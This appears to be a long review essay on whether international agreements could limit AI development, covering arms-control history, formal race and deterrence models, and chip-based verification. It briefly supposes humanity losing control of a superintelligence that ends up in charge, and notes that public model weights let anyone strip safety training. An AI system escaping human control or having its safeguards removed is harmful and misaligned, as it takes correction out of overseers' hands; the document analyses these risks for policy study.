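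Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential. The contrast supports them less strongly than it appears to, because nuclear and biological weapons also differ in how easily they can be checked. Daley cites the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who point out that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Inspectors who visit a factory may also learn commercial secrets. The United States rejected a proposed verification system partly for this reason, and the negotiations collapsed in 2001. Inspectors might also have missed the Soviet biological weapons programme.

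The chemical weapons ban also failed in Syria, which used chemical weapons and did not comply with inspections. The other members responded by suspending some of Syria's rights. Inspectors helped establish what had happened, much as the IAEA did in Iran, but could not stop the violations.

Wasil and colleagues also warn that agreements must keep up with technology. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement decide by consensus, and critics accuse Russia of using this rule to block updates to the arrangement's lists of controlled goods. If an AI agreement had the same rule, one member could block updates and leave it out of date within months.

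### From missiles to AI models

Baker's study is the most optimistic about AI. He reviewed nonproliferation treaties, superpower limits and test bans, using treaty texts, a textbook on monitoring and reports on violations. For each type of treaty, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failure and detected the few known serious violations. Earlier, weaker systems had failed, as the IAEA's did in Iraq. However, his record can't include violations that nobody discovered.

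He then considers the main obstacles to checking large-scale AI training through the chips it uses: secrecy, cost, and the lack of legal authority and precedent. In each case he argues that, with enough preparation, the difficulty would be no greater than one that governments overcame with nuclear weapons. For example, governments might object to disclosing where their data centres are, but the superpowers told each other where they kept their missiles. He also recommends starting with a limited system, since all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The superpowers tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before accepting them for long-range missiles, which mattered more.

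The comparison depends on preparations that nobody had made when Baker wrote, including secure ways of checking chips. He also admits that governments are less willing to accept expensive inspections for AI than they were for nuclear weapons.

Hickey, who works at OpenAI, is more doubtful about inspections. He uses Vaynman and Volpe's idea of distinguishability, which is how easily outsiders can tell civilian from military uses. Distinguishability was high enough for the INF Treaty because missiles are specialised objects. An inspector might confirm that a drone carries a permitted AI model, but the owner could replace the software after the inspector left.

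He suggests thinking of a conversion rate, y/x, where an x percent improvement in the civilian abilities of AI models improves military abilities by y percent. The closer this rate is to 1, the less outsiders can tell about a country's intentions. He would therefore rather limit weapons that use AI than the models themselves. This would preserve most of AI's economic value, and inspectors can at least count missiles and drones, but it would do nothing about a model that is dangerous without a weapon.

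Other researchers rely less on inspectors. Maas (2019), in *How Viable is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?*, argues from nuclear history that international norms can slow the spread of a weapon, and that a network of experts who share aims and influence policy (an "epistemic community") can start arms control. He also draws on the theory of "normal accidents", that very complex systems will sometimes fail however carefully people run them. He expects many military uses of AI to remain prone to such accidents, so he considers promises of "meaningful human control" largely inadequate. If he is right, countries could fully comply with a rule that a person must supervise every weapon and still have a disaster.

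McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, builds on Maas but notes that AI experts have closer ties to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists who worked for governments. He also suggests that rival powers exchange small concessions, with each step depending on the other side's response. He credits experts with helping persuade the Biden administration to issue binding safety rules in October 2023, which President Trump revoked on taking office in January 2025.

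For autonomous weapons, Wan and colleagues recommend that willing states write a treaty without waiting for the great powers, as other states did with cluster munitions. They say 111 states signed that convention, though the United States, Russia and China did not. They believe it has damaged the reputations of countries that use cluster munitions, but they don't measure this, and Russia and Ukraine have both used the munitions openly.

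Daley's three warnings cast doubt on Baker's method of taking the obstacles one at a time. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing. He first warns that the information needed to check compliance is also useful to a spy. Records of how many chips a country has and how busy they are would reveal how quickly it could mobilise its computing power in a crisis. Formal theorists have used the same trade-off between verification and secrecy to explain why arms control is rare.

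The second warning is that better monitoring can mean better spying. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) also addresses this problem. With improved AI tools, an inspecting country could detect more violations and infer more secrets from the same records, including old ones it had kept. The third warning, from 1963, is that politicians decide how much verification is adequate.

Daley thinks these problems feed each other. A country that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents in the other country use this doubt to demand more access, which makes the first country more afraid of spying. He proposes to slow the cycle through joint testing and "filterability", the ability of inspected parties to verify exactly what monitors collected, kept and disclosed.

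Between 1972 and 1991, the superpowers gradually accepted more access and avoided such a spiral. The covers placed on warheads under New START are a simple filter that lets inspectors count the warheads without seeing their design. But a warhead count is a single number that is easy to separate from other secrets, and Daley himself says it is conjecture whether a similar filter could work for AI training against a determined state.

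### The case against a treaty with China

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that better inspections would not solve the underlying problem, because the United States and China want incompatible world orders and each will use AI to gain power whatever agreements it signs. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

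They give two reasons why China would nevertheless favour a treaty. The first is that it intends to cheat. American courts would make American companies obey, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese ones did not have to. The second is that China is behind in chips and the most capable models, so a rule that slowed everyone down would help it catch up. They compare the cheating they expect with that of Germany, which broke the limits that the Treaty of Versailles placed on its armed forces after the First World War, and of the Soviet Union, whose compliance they call extremely poor. They add that a law-abiding country that gives up a weapon also stops learning about it, while the cheater goes on learning.

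Like the critics of an "IAEA for AI", they think AI is unsuited to inspection, because the same model can switch from harmless to harmful work without any change an inspector could see. They also point out that Atoms for Peace sometimes spread expertise to countries that used it for weapons.

Their alternative is for the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and deny China chips, chip-making tools, software and talent. They put the chance that any treaty would restrain authoritarian countries at "essentially zero", and estimate that controlling key supplies could hold China back for five to ten years.

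Parts of this are persuasive. Hickey judged in 2024 that civilian progress in AI was turning into military power only slowly. But Dodge and Hochberg point to Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. Defenders need to find such flaws, which attackers want to exploit. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude, an Anthropic model, largely wrote the section containing this example.) They are also right that a treaty with weak checks would burden whichever side had the more independent courts.

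Their evidence that China would cheat on arms control is thinner. They rely mainly on its conduct in trade and name no arms control agreement that it has broken. They also say that computing power does not lend itself to inspections or ceilings, yet their own policy depends on tracking chips well enough to keep them from China. They admit that this tracking currently works badly. Singapore has charged three men over servers containing restricted chips, and Chinese organisations have sought access to such chips through cloud companies. If governments can improve the tracking enough to enforce an embargo, some of the same methods should help enforce a treaty, though a treaty would also require access inside China.

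### How violations came to light

Dodge and Hochberg refer readers to a 2025 State Department report for cases of Soviet and Russian cheating. The record in the better-known cases is mixed, as the table shows.

| Agreement | Violation or alleged violation | How others learned of it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty of Versailles | Germany rearmed | The other powers knew | No effective punishment |
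| Biological Weapons Convention | Secret Soviet weapons programme | Defectors | Russia admitted the programme in 1992 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Large Soviet radar in a forbidden place, near Krasnoyarsk | American satellites, in 1983 | The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and dismantled the radar |
| NPT | Secret Iranian nuclear work | An exiled opposition group, in 2002 | Inspections, sanctions and the 2015 deal |
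| INF Treaty | Russian ground-launched cruise missile, which Russia says was legal | American intelligence; Washington made the charge public in 2014 | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| New START | Russia refused to resume inspections | It was obvious at once | Russia suspended its participation in 2023 |

Dodge and Hochberg are right that Moscow sometimes signed agreements and broke them, but the record supports a narrower claim than theirs, that Moscow cheated mainly where it had a good chance of hiding it. The biological programme was a huge violation of a treaty that had no inspectors. The accusation about the cruise missile came years after the INF inspections ended in 2001. Baker reports that both countries are widely considered to have mostly complied with the central limits, those on launchers and warheads.

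Inspectors discovered few of these violations themselves. Satellites, spies, defectors and exiles uncovered more. Inspections may still have deterred cheating at the places inspectors could visit. An AI treaty would therefore need protection for whistleblowers and good intelligence as well as inspectors.

Other governments knew of or strongly suspected violations of the Versailles and INF treaties but failed to reverse them. Even perfect verification of an AI treaty would be of little use if the parties had not decided how to respond to a violation, or if they learned of it only after someone had trained and copied the forbidden model. Daley therefore wants checks during training and penalties agreed in advance.

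A country can also withdraw from an agreement openly, without cheating. Wasil and colleagues note that, according to IAEA reports, Iran was still complying with the 2015 nuclear deal when the United States withdrew and restored sanctions. A country that has already made concessions loses about as much from an open withdrawal as from cheating. Chinese officials could ask whether an American promise on AI would last beyond an election.

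Dodge and Hochberg also reject the popular view that arms control helped to manage and end the Cold War. Perkovich holds that view in *No Losers*, but agrees that the system may now be beyond repair. He blames new technologies, contests among more than two powers, and domestic politics that punish compromise.

### Did success depend on parity?

The superpowers agreed to limit their main arsenals only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. The Baruch Plan had failed while the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons. By 1972, when the two countries agreed to these limits, each could destroy the other. If this parity was necessary for agreement, an AI treaty will be difficult as long as one country is ahead and believes it can stay ahead.

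*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100, using six features such as the depth of inspectors' access and whether inspections were automatic. START scored 58.69, New START 56.84 and the INF Treaty 53.74, compared with 18.82 for the Biological Weapons Convention. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were many exceptions. The paper attributes the highest scores to "political symmetry", meaning that each superpower had the same reasons to demand rigorous checks and the same ability to insist on them.

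None of the six features measures symmetry, so this explanation is the researchers' interpretation of the scores. It also fits the 2015 Iran deal badly. That deal was one of their top four, with a score of 48.82, though Iran was far weaker than the powers it negotiated with. Those powers obtained intrusive inspections because they could offer relief from sanctions.

Other agreements suggest that the two sides did not need equal numbers of weapons. The United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union when they signed the partial test ban. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. It may have mattered more that neither side expected to win by refusing an agreement. The 2023 article *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* makes a compatible but more general argument that success depends on whether countries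 want a limit, given a weapon's military value and its horrors, and on whether a limit is feasible.

Daley therefore compares only methods of verification. He accepts that the prospect of a lasting monopoly on advanced AI might leave no basis for restraint, because a leading country that expected to win one would have no reason to warn its rival. But if neither country is sure that a lead will last, both may prefer some warning to none. Such an agreement would be much more limited than START, because each country could keep building more powerful systems.

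Dodge and Hochberg's policy is designed to keep China from reaching parity. If it works, the United States will have little reason to negotiate, and their prediction that no treaty can succeed will be hard to test. If it fails, or if the American advantage runs out after the five to ten years they expect, the two countries may be closer to the position of the United States and the Soviet Union in 1972, but with AI systems far more powerful than today's.

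## Models of races, agreements and deterrence

Formal models let theorists change one assumption and see what follows, which historians cannot do with past events. Theorists specify what each country wants, what it can do and what it can observe, then work out what a rational government would choose. This shows which conclusions follow from which assumptions, but not whether the assumptions are true. The models below also mostly treat a country as a single decision maker, which leaves out the influence of individuals such as Baruch and Groves.

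### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

In the prisoner's dilemma, which two mathematicians at RAND devised in 1950, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both betray. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each will hunt the stag only if he trusts the other to do the same.

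People who think an AI race is unavoidable usually think of it as a prisoner's dilemma. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes this view and quotes one of its proponents: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button."

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out which beliefs lead to which game. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Two countries each choose between careful and accelerated development, and exactly one of them gets to AGI first. A country that accelerates is likelier to beat a careful one, but if either accelerates, both bear the cost of the extra danger. A country whose rival is being careful will be tempted to accelerate if

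(½ − x)(A − B) > d

where A and B are the values of coming first and second, x is a careful country's chance of beating an accelerating one, and d is the cost of the danger to each country.

Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a careful country has a one-in-four chance of beating an accelerating one. The left side is then ¼ × (100 − 20), or 20. The table shows what a country can expect when the loss from the danger is below 20 and when it is above 20.

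| | Danger costs 10 | Danger costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| Its rival accelerates alone | 30 | 10 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

When the danger is set at 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When it is set at 30, they are in a stag hunt. Neither gains by accelerating if the other holds back, but each should still accelerate if the other does. Agreeing that AI is dangerous is therefore not enough. In this example, each government must also be at least two-thirds sure (20 divided by 30) that the other will hold back. If the danger were set at 100, being one-fifth sure would be enough.

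The bad outcome in the stag hunt depends on the assumption that one reckless country creates all the danger, so a second has no reason to hold back. If a second racer made disaster more likely, a government might have reason to stay careful even after its rival had started racing. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this would change the game.

They also model countries that choose repeatedly, so that each can punish the other for accelerating by accelerating too. But the game ends when someone develops AGI, so the threat of punishment is weak if there may be no later rounds. Cooperation is easiest when AGI seems far off and careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime, so governments may find an agreement easiest to keep when it seems least urgent. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, reaches a somewhat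 more hopeful result. It finds that adding dangers that accumulate, such as misuse and proliferation, could create conditions for cooperation.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that the United States and China both have a vital interest in avoiding a race, because either could lose it, it could start a war, and humanity could lose control of the winning system. They doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, at least in public, and they see much less secrecy and control over technology than in the nuclear arms race. The United States has also repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. If they are right, the two countries are in a stag hunt, where each does best to hold back if the other does, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, where each does best to race whatever the other does. A government that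 mistook the first for the second would start the race it fears, because its rival would then have good reason to follow. But a country's public behaviour is limited evidence, since it could race in secret, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project.

### How much can a country afford to reveal?

In 2016 the world spent about 2.2 percent of its output on armed forces. Two rivals that cut back together could save money without changing the balance between them, but they rarely do. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this explanation is insufficient, because a country could remove the fear by letting inspectors go anywhere.

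They argue that countries refuse because inspectors also learn things that would help in a war. In their model, one country may arm in secret while another watches it. The watcher has some chance of detecting a violation with its spies and satellites. If the first country becomes more transparent, that chance rises, but the watcher may also do better in any later war or arms race. An agreement must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the watcher would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

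A toy case shows how the two requirements can conflict. Suppose an agreement is worth 4 to each side, undetected cheating is worth 6, and a resumed race is worth 0. Inspectors catch a cheater with probability p, and the race then resumes. A country will comply if

4 ≥ 6(1 − p)

so p must be at least 1/3. Now suppose that monitoring costs each side c × p in lost security, whether or not it cheats. At the lowest workable level of monitoring, the agreement is worth 4 − c/3. That is 2 if c is 6, and −1 if c is 15. The agreement is worth having only if c is below 12. Above that, any monitoring strict enough to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth, even if both governments are perfectly sincere.

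The toy case treats lost security as a steady loss, but Coe and Vaynman consider a more specific danger. The watcher may learn so much that attacking or building up its own forces becomes its best option, and it can't credibly promise not to do so. They prove that without this danger some agreement is always possible, however tempting cheating may be. In an appendix, they show that their main results still hold when both sides can arm. But their model assumes that a country can make only modest progress before its rival can react, which might not be true of a sudden breakthrough in AI.

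They test the theory on three periods, using officials' assessments where they can. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. The United States was supporting plots against him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Saddam therefore had good reason to keep inspectors out even with nothing to hide, but senior American officials took his refusal as a sign of guilt.

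Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or aircraft. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. Checking the other forces would have required inspectors, and Britain feared they would discover how low its military stocks were, which one minister called "the bareness of the cupboard". The Cold War agreements also limited weapons that rivals could check without learning much else. Most covered weapons that satellites could count, and the INF Treaty's inspections kept most secrets hidden from foreigners.

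These arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, which shows that they were important but not how much of that spending agreements would have prevented if there had been no trade-off. The claim about Iraq is also too strong. Coe and Vaynman say that the war would not have happened if inspections had posed no threat to Saddam, because the United States could then have confirmed that he had disarmed. They believe the United States wanted to overthrow him largely because of the weapons. If it also had other reasons, it might have gone to war even if inspectors had been given complete access.

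The theory gives mixed predictions for AI. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be mild where sites are large, few and separate from other secrets, and severe where an activity is small, quick and similar to civilian work. They also expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships. The largest AI data centres are easy to find, but a country's armed forces and its most valuable companies may use the same computers.

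They suggest that a neutral inspector could report only whether a country had complied and keep everything else confidential. This would remove the trade-off in principle, but both sides would have to believe that the inspector was honest and that no spy had joined its team. The UN inspectors in Iraq did not meet that condition.

### Cutting corners to win

Rivals may also skimp on safety to go faster. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early model of this. According to a summary by Abraham and colleagues, the teams' level of care, and therefore the risk of disaster, depends on their research ability, their hostility to each other and what they know. The model shows that some interventions lower the risk, but it doesn't explain why the teams invest in the race.

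*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two countries that learn about a technology gradually and partly by luck. In each period, a country can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the powerful version makes a country more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both countries. A country that has fully mastered the technology cannot cause a disaster, so waiting is safer as long as the rival also waits.

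The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 in a disaster. Here e measures the enmity between them and lies between 0 and 1, so each would rather lose than suffer a disaster. More enmity never makes the race safer in this model. The model does not cover leaders who think a rival's victory would be at least as bad as a disaster.

In this model, making a technology safer can raise the total risk of disaster. In an example with low enmity (e = 0.3), one country starts ahead. If each use of the most powerful version carries a risk of disaster above about 20 percent, neither country deploys anything while the gap lasts, and if the laggard catches up, both deploy only the weaker version. Below about 17 percent, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. Cutting the risk per use from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because countries that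 had been holding back the most powerful version would deploy it.

This effect, known as risk compensation, ends once a technology is safe enough, and further improvements then always reduce the total risk. Improvements are also more likely to reduce the risk when the rivals are bitter enemies, who would take the gamble regardless. And the effect occurs only if governments know roughly how dangerous the technology is. A government that wrongly believed its system was safe would deploy it anyway, so better safety work could only help. Risk compensation is therefore a reason to combine safety research with limits on deployment, rather than to do less of it.

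In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the effect of falling behind depends on the rivals. A laggard that is weak or doesn't much mind losing holds back unless it catches up. A capable laggard facing a hated rival cuts corners on safety, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. This makes a close race safer between bitter, capable rivals, although Hatz credits the model with revealing the particular dangers of closely matched competitors. An embargo that keeps China slightly behind the United States might therefore be more dangerous than either parity or a very large lead.

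*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for this. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's previous move, so attitude to risk alone could not explain their choices. People playing a game have much less at stake than governments and no advisers to restrain them, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect but gives little evidence of its size.

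### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang prefer deterrence to agreements and describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM). In Hatz's account, each state's AI infrastructure is vulnerable to attack by the others, which could deter any of them from trying to dominate the rest through superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors combine MAIM with efforts to make the United States more competitive and to keep dangerous AI from rogue actors.

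Mutual Assured AI Malfunction takes its name from mutual assured destruction, but the threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is in one respect more believable than the threat of nuclear retaliation. Sabotage happens before the rival succeeds, when it may still save the country that carries it out, whereas a country that retaliates after a nuclear attack has already lost nearly everything and can't get it back. However, a nuclear attack is a single event, while progress towards superintelligence could consist of many small steps, none of which seems worth a war.

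A government would carry out the threat only if sabotage looked better than waiting. Suppose it counts a rival's dominance as a loss of 100 and a nuclear war as a loss of 400. It thinks sabotage has a 50 percent chance of stopping the rival's AI project and a 5 percent chance of starting a nuclear war. The expected loss from sabotage is 5 percent of 400, or 20. The expected benefit is 50 percent of 100, or 50, multiplied by the chance that the project would otherwise succeed. Sabotage is better than waiting only if the government puts that chance above 40 percent. These numbers are invented, but they help show where each objection to MAIM applies.

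A state may find it very hard to tell whether a rival's project has a 40 percent chance of success. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. They also expect leaders with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. Supporters of MAIM can reply that projects this large are difficult to hide, and that Soviet spies got into even the Manhattan Project. But a state can know what a rival is building and still not know how close it is to finishing.

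What should trigger an attack is also unclear. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless, such as training a better model. They think an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI were obviously improving itself very quickly. That threshold would be clear but might come too late. A vague threshold could still deter a cautious government, which would stay well away from it, but a bolder government might cross it by accident.

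The chance of stopping the project is also uncertain. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and the alternative is to strike data centres in a country with nuclear weapons, which raises the most serious objection, the risk of escalation. If the chance of nuclear war in the example rises from 5 percent to more than 12.5 percent, sabotage is not worthwhile even when the rival is certain to succeed. A rival who knows this can ignore the threat. But governments don't always reason this way. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think either country might do the same to stop its rival from gaining a decisive advantage. If so, the threat is credible but extremely dangerous.

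Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare the alternatives with an open race, which they also consider extremely dangerous. Rendall and colleagues quote their warning that officials who fear falling behind might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control". MAIM seems stronger as an objection to racing than as a plan for stability. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to stay well ahead and use part of its lead to make superintelligence safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that he seems to assume China would let this happen without attacking first.

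Other theorists would use deterrence to protect AI projects. According to Hatz, Baum and colleagues suggested in 2022 that rivals could coexist fairly peacefully if each credibly threatened to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure. This threat would make sabotage riskier and so weaken MAIM. A government that wanted both would have to persuade its rival that some attacks on data centres were acceptable while others were a cause for war.

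### How much depends on a winner taking all?

MAIM depends almost entirely on the assumption that winning the race brings a large advantage, since a government has little reason to risk war over a project that would give its rival only a modest one. The prisoner's dilemma also depends on this assumption. In the example where coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20, suppose coming second is worth 80 instead. The temptation to accelerate falls from 20 to 5, so a danger that reduces the payoff by 10 is now enough to turn the game into a stag hunt.

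Coe and Vaynman's trade-off can arise over any weapon, but a bigger prize makes it harder to resolve. If undetected cheating in the toy case is worth 12 instead of 6, inspectors must catch cheaters two-thirds of the time, and the agreement is worth having only if c is below 6. If c is below 4, an agreement is possible however large the prize, because its value exceeds the drawbacks of even certain detection. Stafford and colleagues assume a single winner, but risk compensation can probably also occur without one, since it requires only a government that weighs the benefits of deploying a system against the danger.

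Other models also suggest that a decisive prize makes races more dangerous or harder to prevent. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance increases the chance of victory more. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a bargain similar to the NPT's, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Both sides may keep this bargain without an outside enforcer. But when being the leading power is very valuable, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is within certain limits.

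Scholars disagree about whether the winner of an AI race would take all. The political scientist James Fearon, cited by Rendall and colleagues, argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear forces in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to erase any lead. Abraham and colleagues note that the second country might even do better by benefiting from the first one's efforts. Contributors to Perry World House's 2025 collection consider whether AGI would change the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive abilities. If it mainly spread those abilities, nobody would win outright, and the problem would be closer to nonproliferation than to a race between two powers.

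Rendall and colleagues think that if people lose control of a superintelligence, the system may end up in charge. A government that expected this would see no advantage in winning the race. In Abraham and colleagues' formula, A would then be no greater than B, and the government would have no reason to accelerate even if its rival did.

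## Could an agreement on AI be verified? Technical studies

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is partly an engineering problem, because inspectors would need a way to tell whether a country is training a forbidden AI system without exposing its other secrets. Most people who have studied this start with chips, because training a leading system currently requires a great many of them. Under their plans, inspectors would count the chips and check what they are used for, much as the IAEA accounts for uranium.

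### Chips compared with uranium

In some ways chips are easier to control than uranium. Inspectors can count them exactly, which is impossible with nuclear material in powders or liquids. Chips are also expensive. Scher and colleagues, who drafted a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power.)

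Very few companies can make the best chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, that TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors, and that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90 percent. Uranium enrichment is more widespread, and Pakistan, North Korea and Iran have all done it. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a secret factory for leading AI chips is not feasible today because it would be too large and complex.

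Inspectors trying to count AI chips might do best to work at the plants that make memory or at those that package chips by joining processors to memory. According to *Measured from the feed* (2026), the four largest designers of AI chips took about 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor production. An inspector at a processor factory would therefore have to pick out the AI chips from a much larger number of other products.

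Once chips have left the factory, they are harder to find than nuclear material. They give off no radiation, so inspectors can't detect a few crates of them from a distance. But a working data centre gives off heat and uses a lot of electricity. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that infrared imaging can reveal undeclared data centres, but that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often this kind of detection raises false alarms.

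Businesses use the same chips for harmless purposes, so finding 10,000 of them would prove very little. Confiscating them would not destroy a model if someone had already copied its weights elsewhere. *We need a hardware moratorium now* adds that once a model's weights are public, anyone can remove its safety training for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to train.

Running a copied model takes far fewer chips than training one. *The Closing Window* (2026) would therefore let people keep running existing systems, on the grounds that these are not catastrophically dangerous. If someone created a system that was, inspectors would have to monitor even small clusters of chips capable of running it, so controls on chips are much more useful before a dangerous model exists than afterwards.

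Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* describes how developers increasingly improve results by running a finished model for longer, which could reduce this problem. If that continues in the products they release, Ord expects possession of the weights to matter somewhat less, presumably because a thief with few chips could not get the best results from them. But a limit on training would not cover any improvement that came from running a model for longer.

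### How many chips does it take?

The number of chips a training run needs is

chips = total operations ÷ (useful operations per chip per second × seconds)

Suppose a training run takes 5 × 10^26 operations and each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Finishing in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, would take about 145,000 chips. At $31,000 each, they would cost about $4.5 billion. If each drew a kilowatt, they would use 145 megawatts, nearly a thousand times the average power that Ansari's figures imply for training BLOOM, an earlier language model.

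William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI's training run for GPT-6 Astra, one of today's largest, probably lasted four to six months and used more than 100,000 chips. He compares hiding a project of that size to stealing the Louvre's whole Renaissance collection rather than just the Mona Lisa.

As algorithms improve, achieving the same result takes less computing. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, it takes a ninth as much after two years.

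| Years later | Operations for the same result | Chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | 145,000 |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10^25 | 16,000 |
| 4 | 6.2 × 10^24 | 1,800 |
| 6 | 6.9 × 10^23 | 200 |

A treaty that banned training runs above 10^26 operations would stop a project that exceeded the limit, but two years later it would allow developers to build the same system with fewer operations. To keep the permitted capability constant, the parties would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year, and with each cut inspectors would have to watch more sites, including smaller ones.

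Regulators, by contrast, face pressure to raise their computing thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations have high-impact capabilities. Ansari cites advice to raise this to 10^26, and notes that the computing used for leading systems has doubled about every six months. Raising the threshold makes sense for a regulator who wants to cover only the leading models of the day, but a treaty meant to cap what anyone can build needs a threshold that falls over time.

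The threefold rate is an assumption, and a treaty would probably lower it, because researchers often need many chips to test whether a new algorithm works at scale. But progress is unlikely to stop as long as the research is legal.

### Checking what the chips do

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into checking that declared data centres are being used as their owners claim and checking that nobody is using undeclared chips. They consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Their report, a RAND working paper that had not been formally peer-reviewed, draws on earlier studies and 18 interviews with experts.

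Counting chips in declared data centres requires no new technology. Inspectors could visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that this could start immediately if governments granted access. It also describes a way to locate chips remotely. Servers in known places send a chip a signal and time its reply. Since nothing travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 km from the server. This method would need new chips or an extra processor beside each existing one, and it would fail if someone extracted the secret key that identifies the chip.

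Cameras can't show what a chip is computing. Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done and inspectors verify the entries, partly by rerunning some of the work. The inspectors then check whether the chip time the register doesn't explain is enough for a forbidden run.

Like the IAEA's accounts, this method works less well at larger sites. Suppose inspectors can explain 95 percent of the work done by a million chips. The other 5 percent, equal to 50,000 chips working full time, could finish the example run in about 290 days. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the same run would take 32 days two years later.

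Repeating the work also requires a data centre that both governments trust not to leak their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. During training, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust the model, whereas a finished model that answers in text sends out very little. Inspectors could leave fast connections within groups of, for example, 128 chips but make those between groups very slow. The groups could still answer questions but could not efficiently train a large model together. This would probably require only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see any code. It is a promising candidate for the kind of filter Daley was looking for, because inspectors could confirm compliance while learning little else.

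Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | What it would do | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record a chip's activity for confidential analysis | Some versions are already common; unsolved problems remain, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Engineers could add some to existing chips; the strongest need redesigned hardware |
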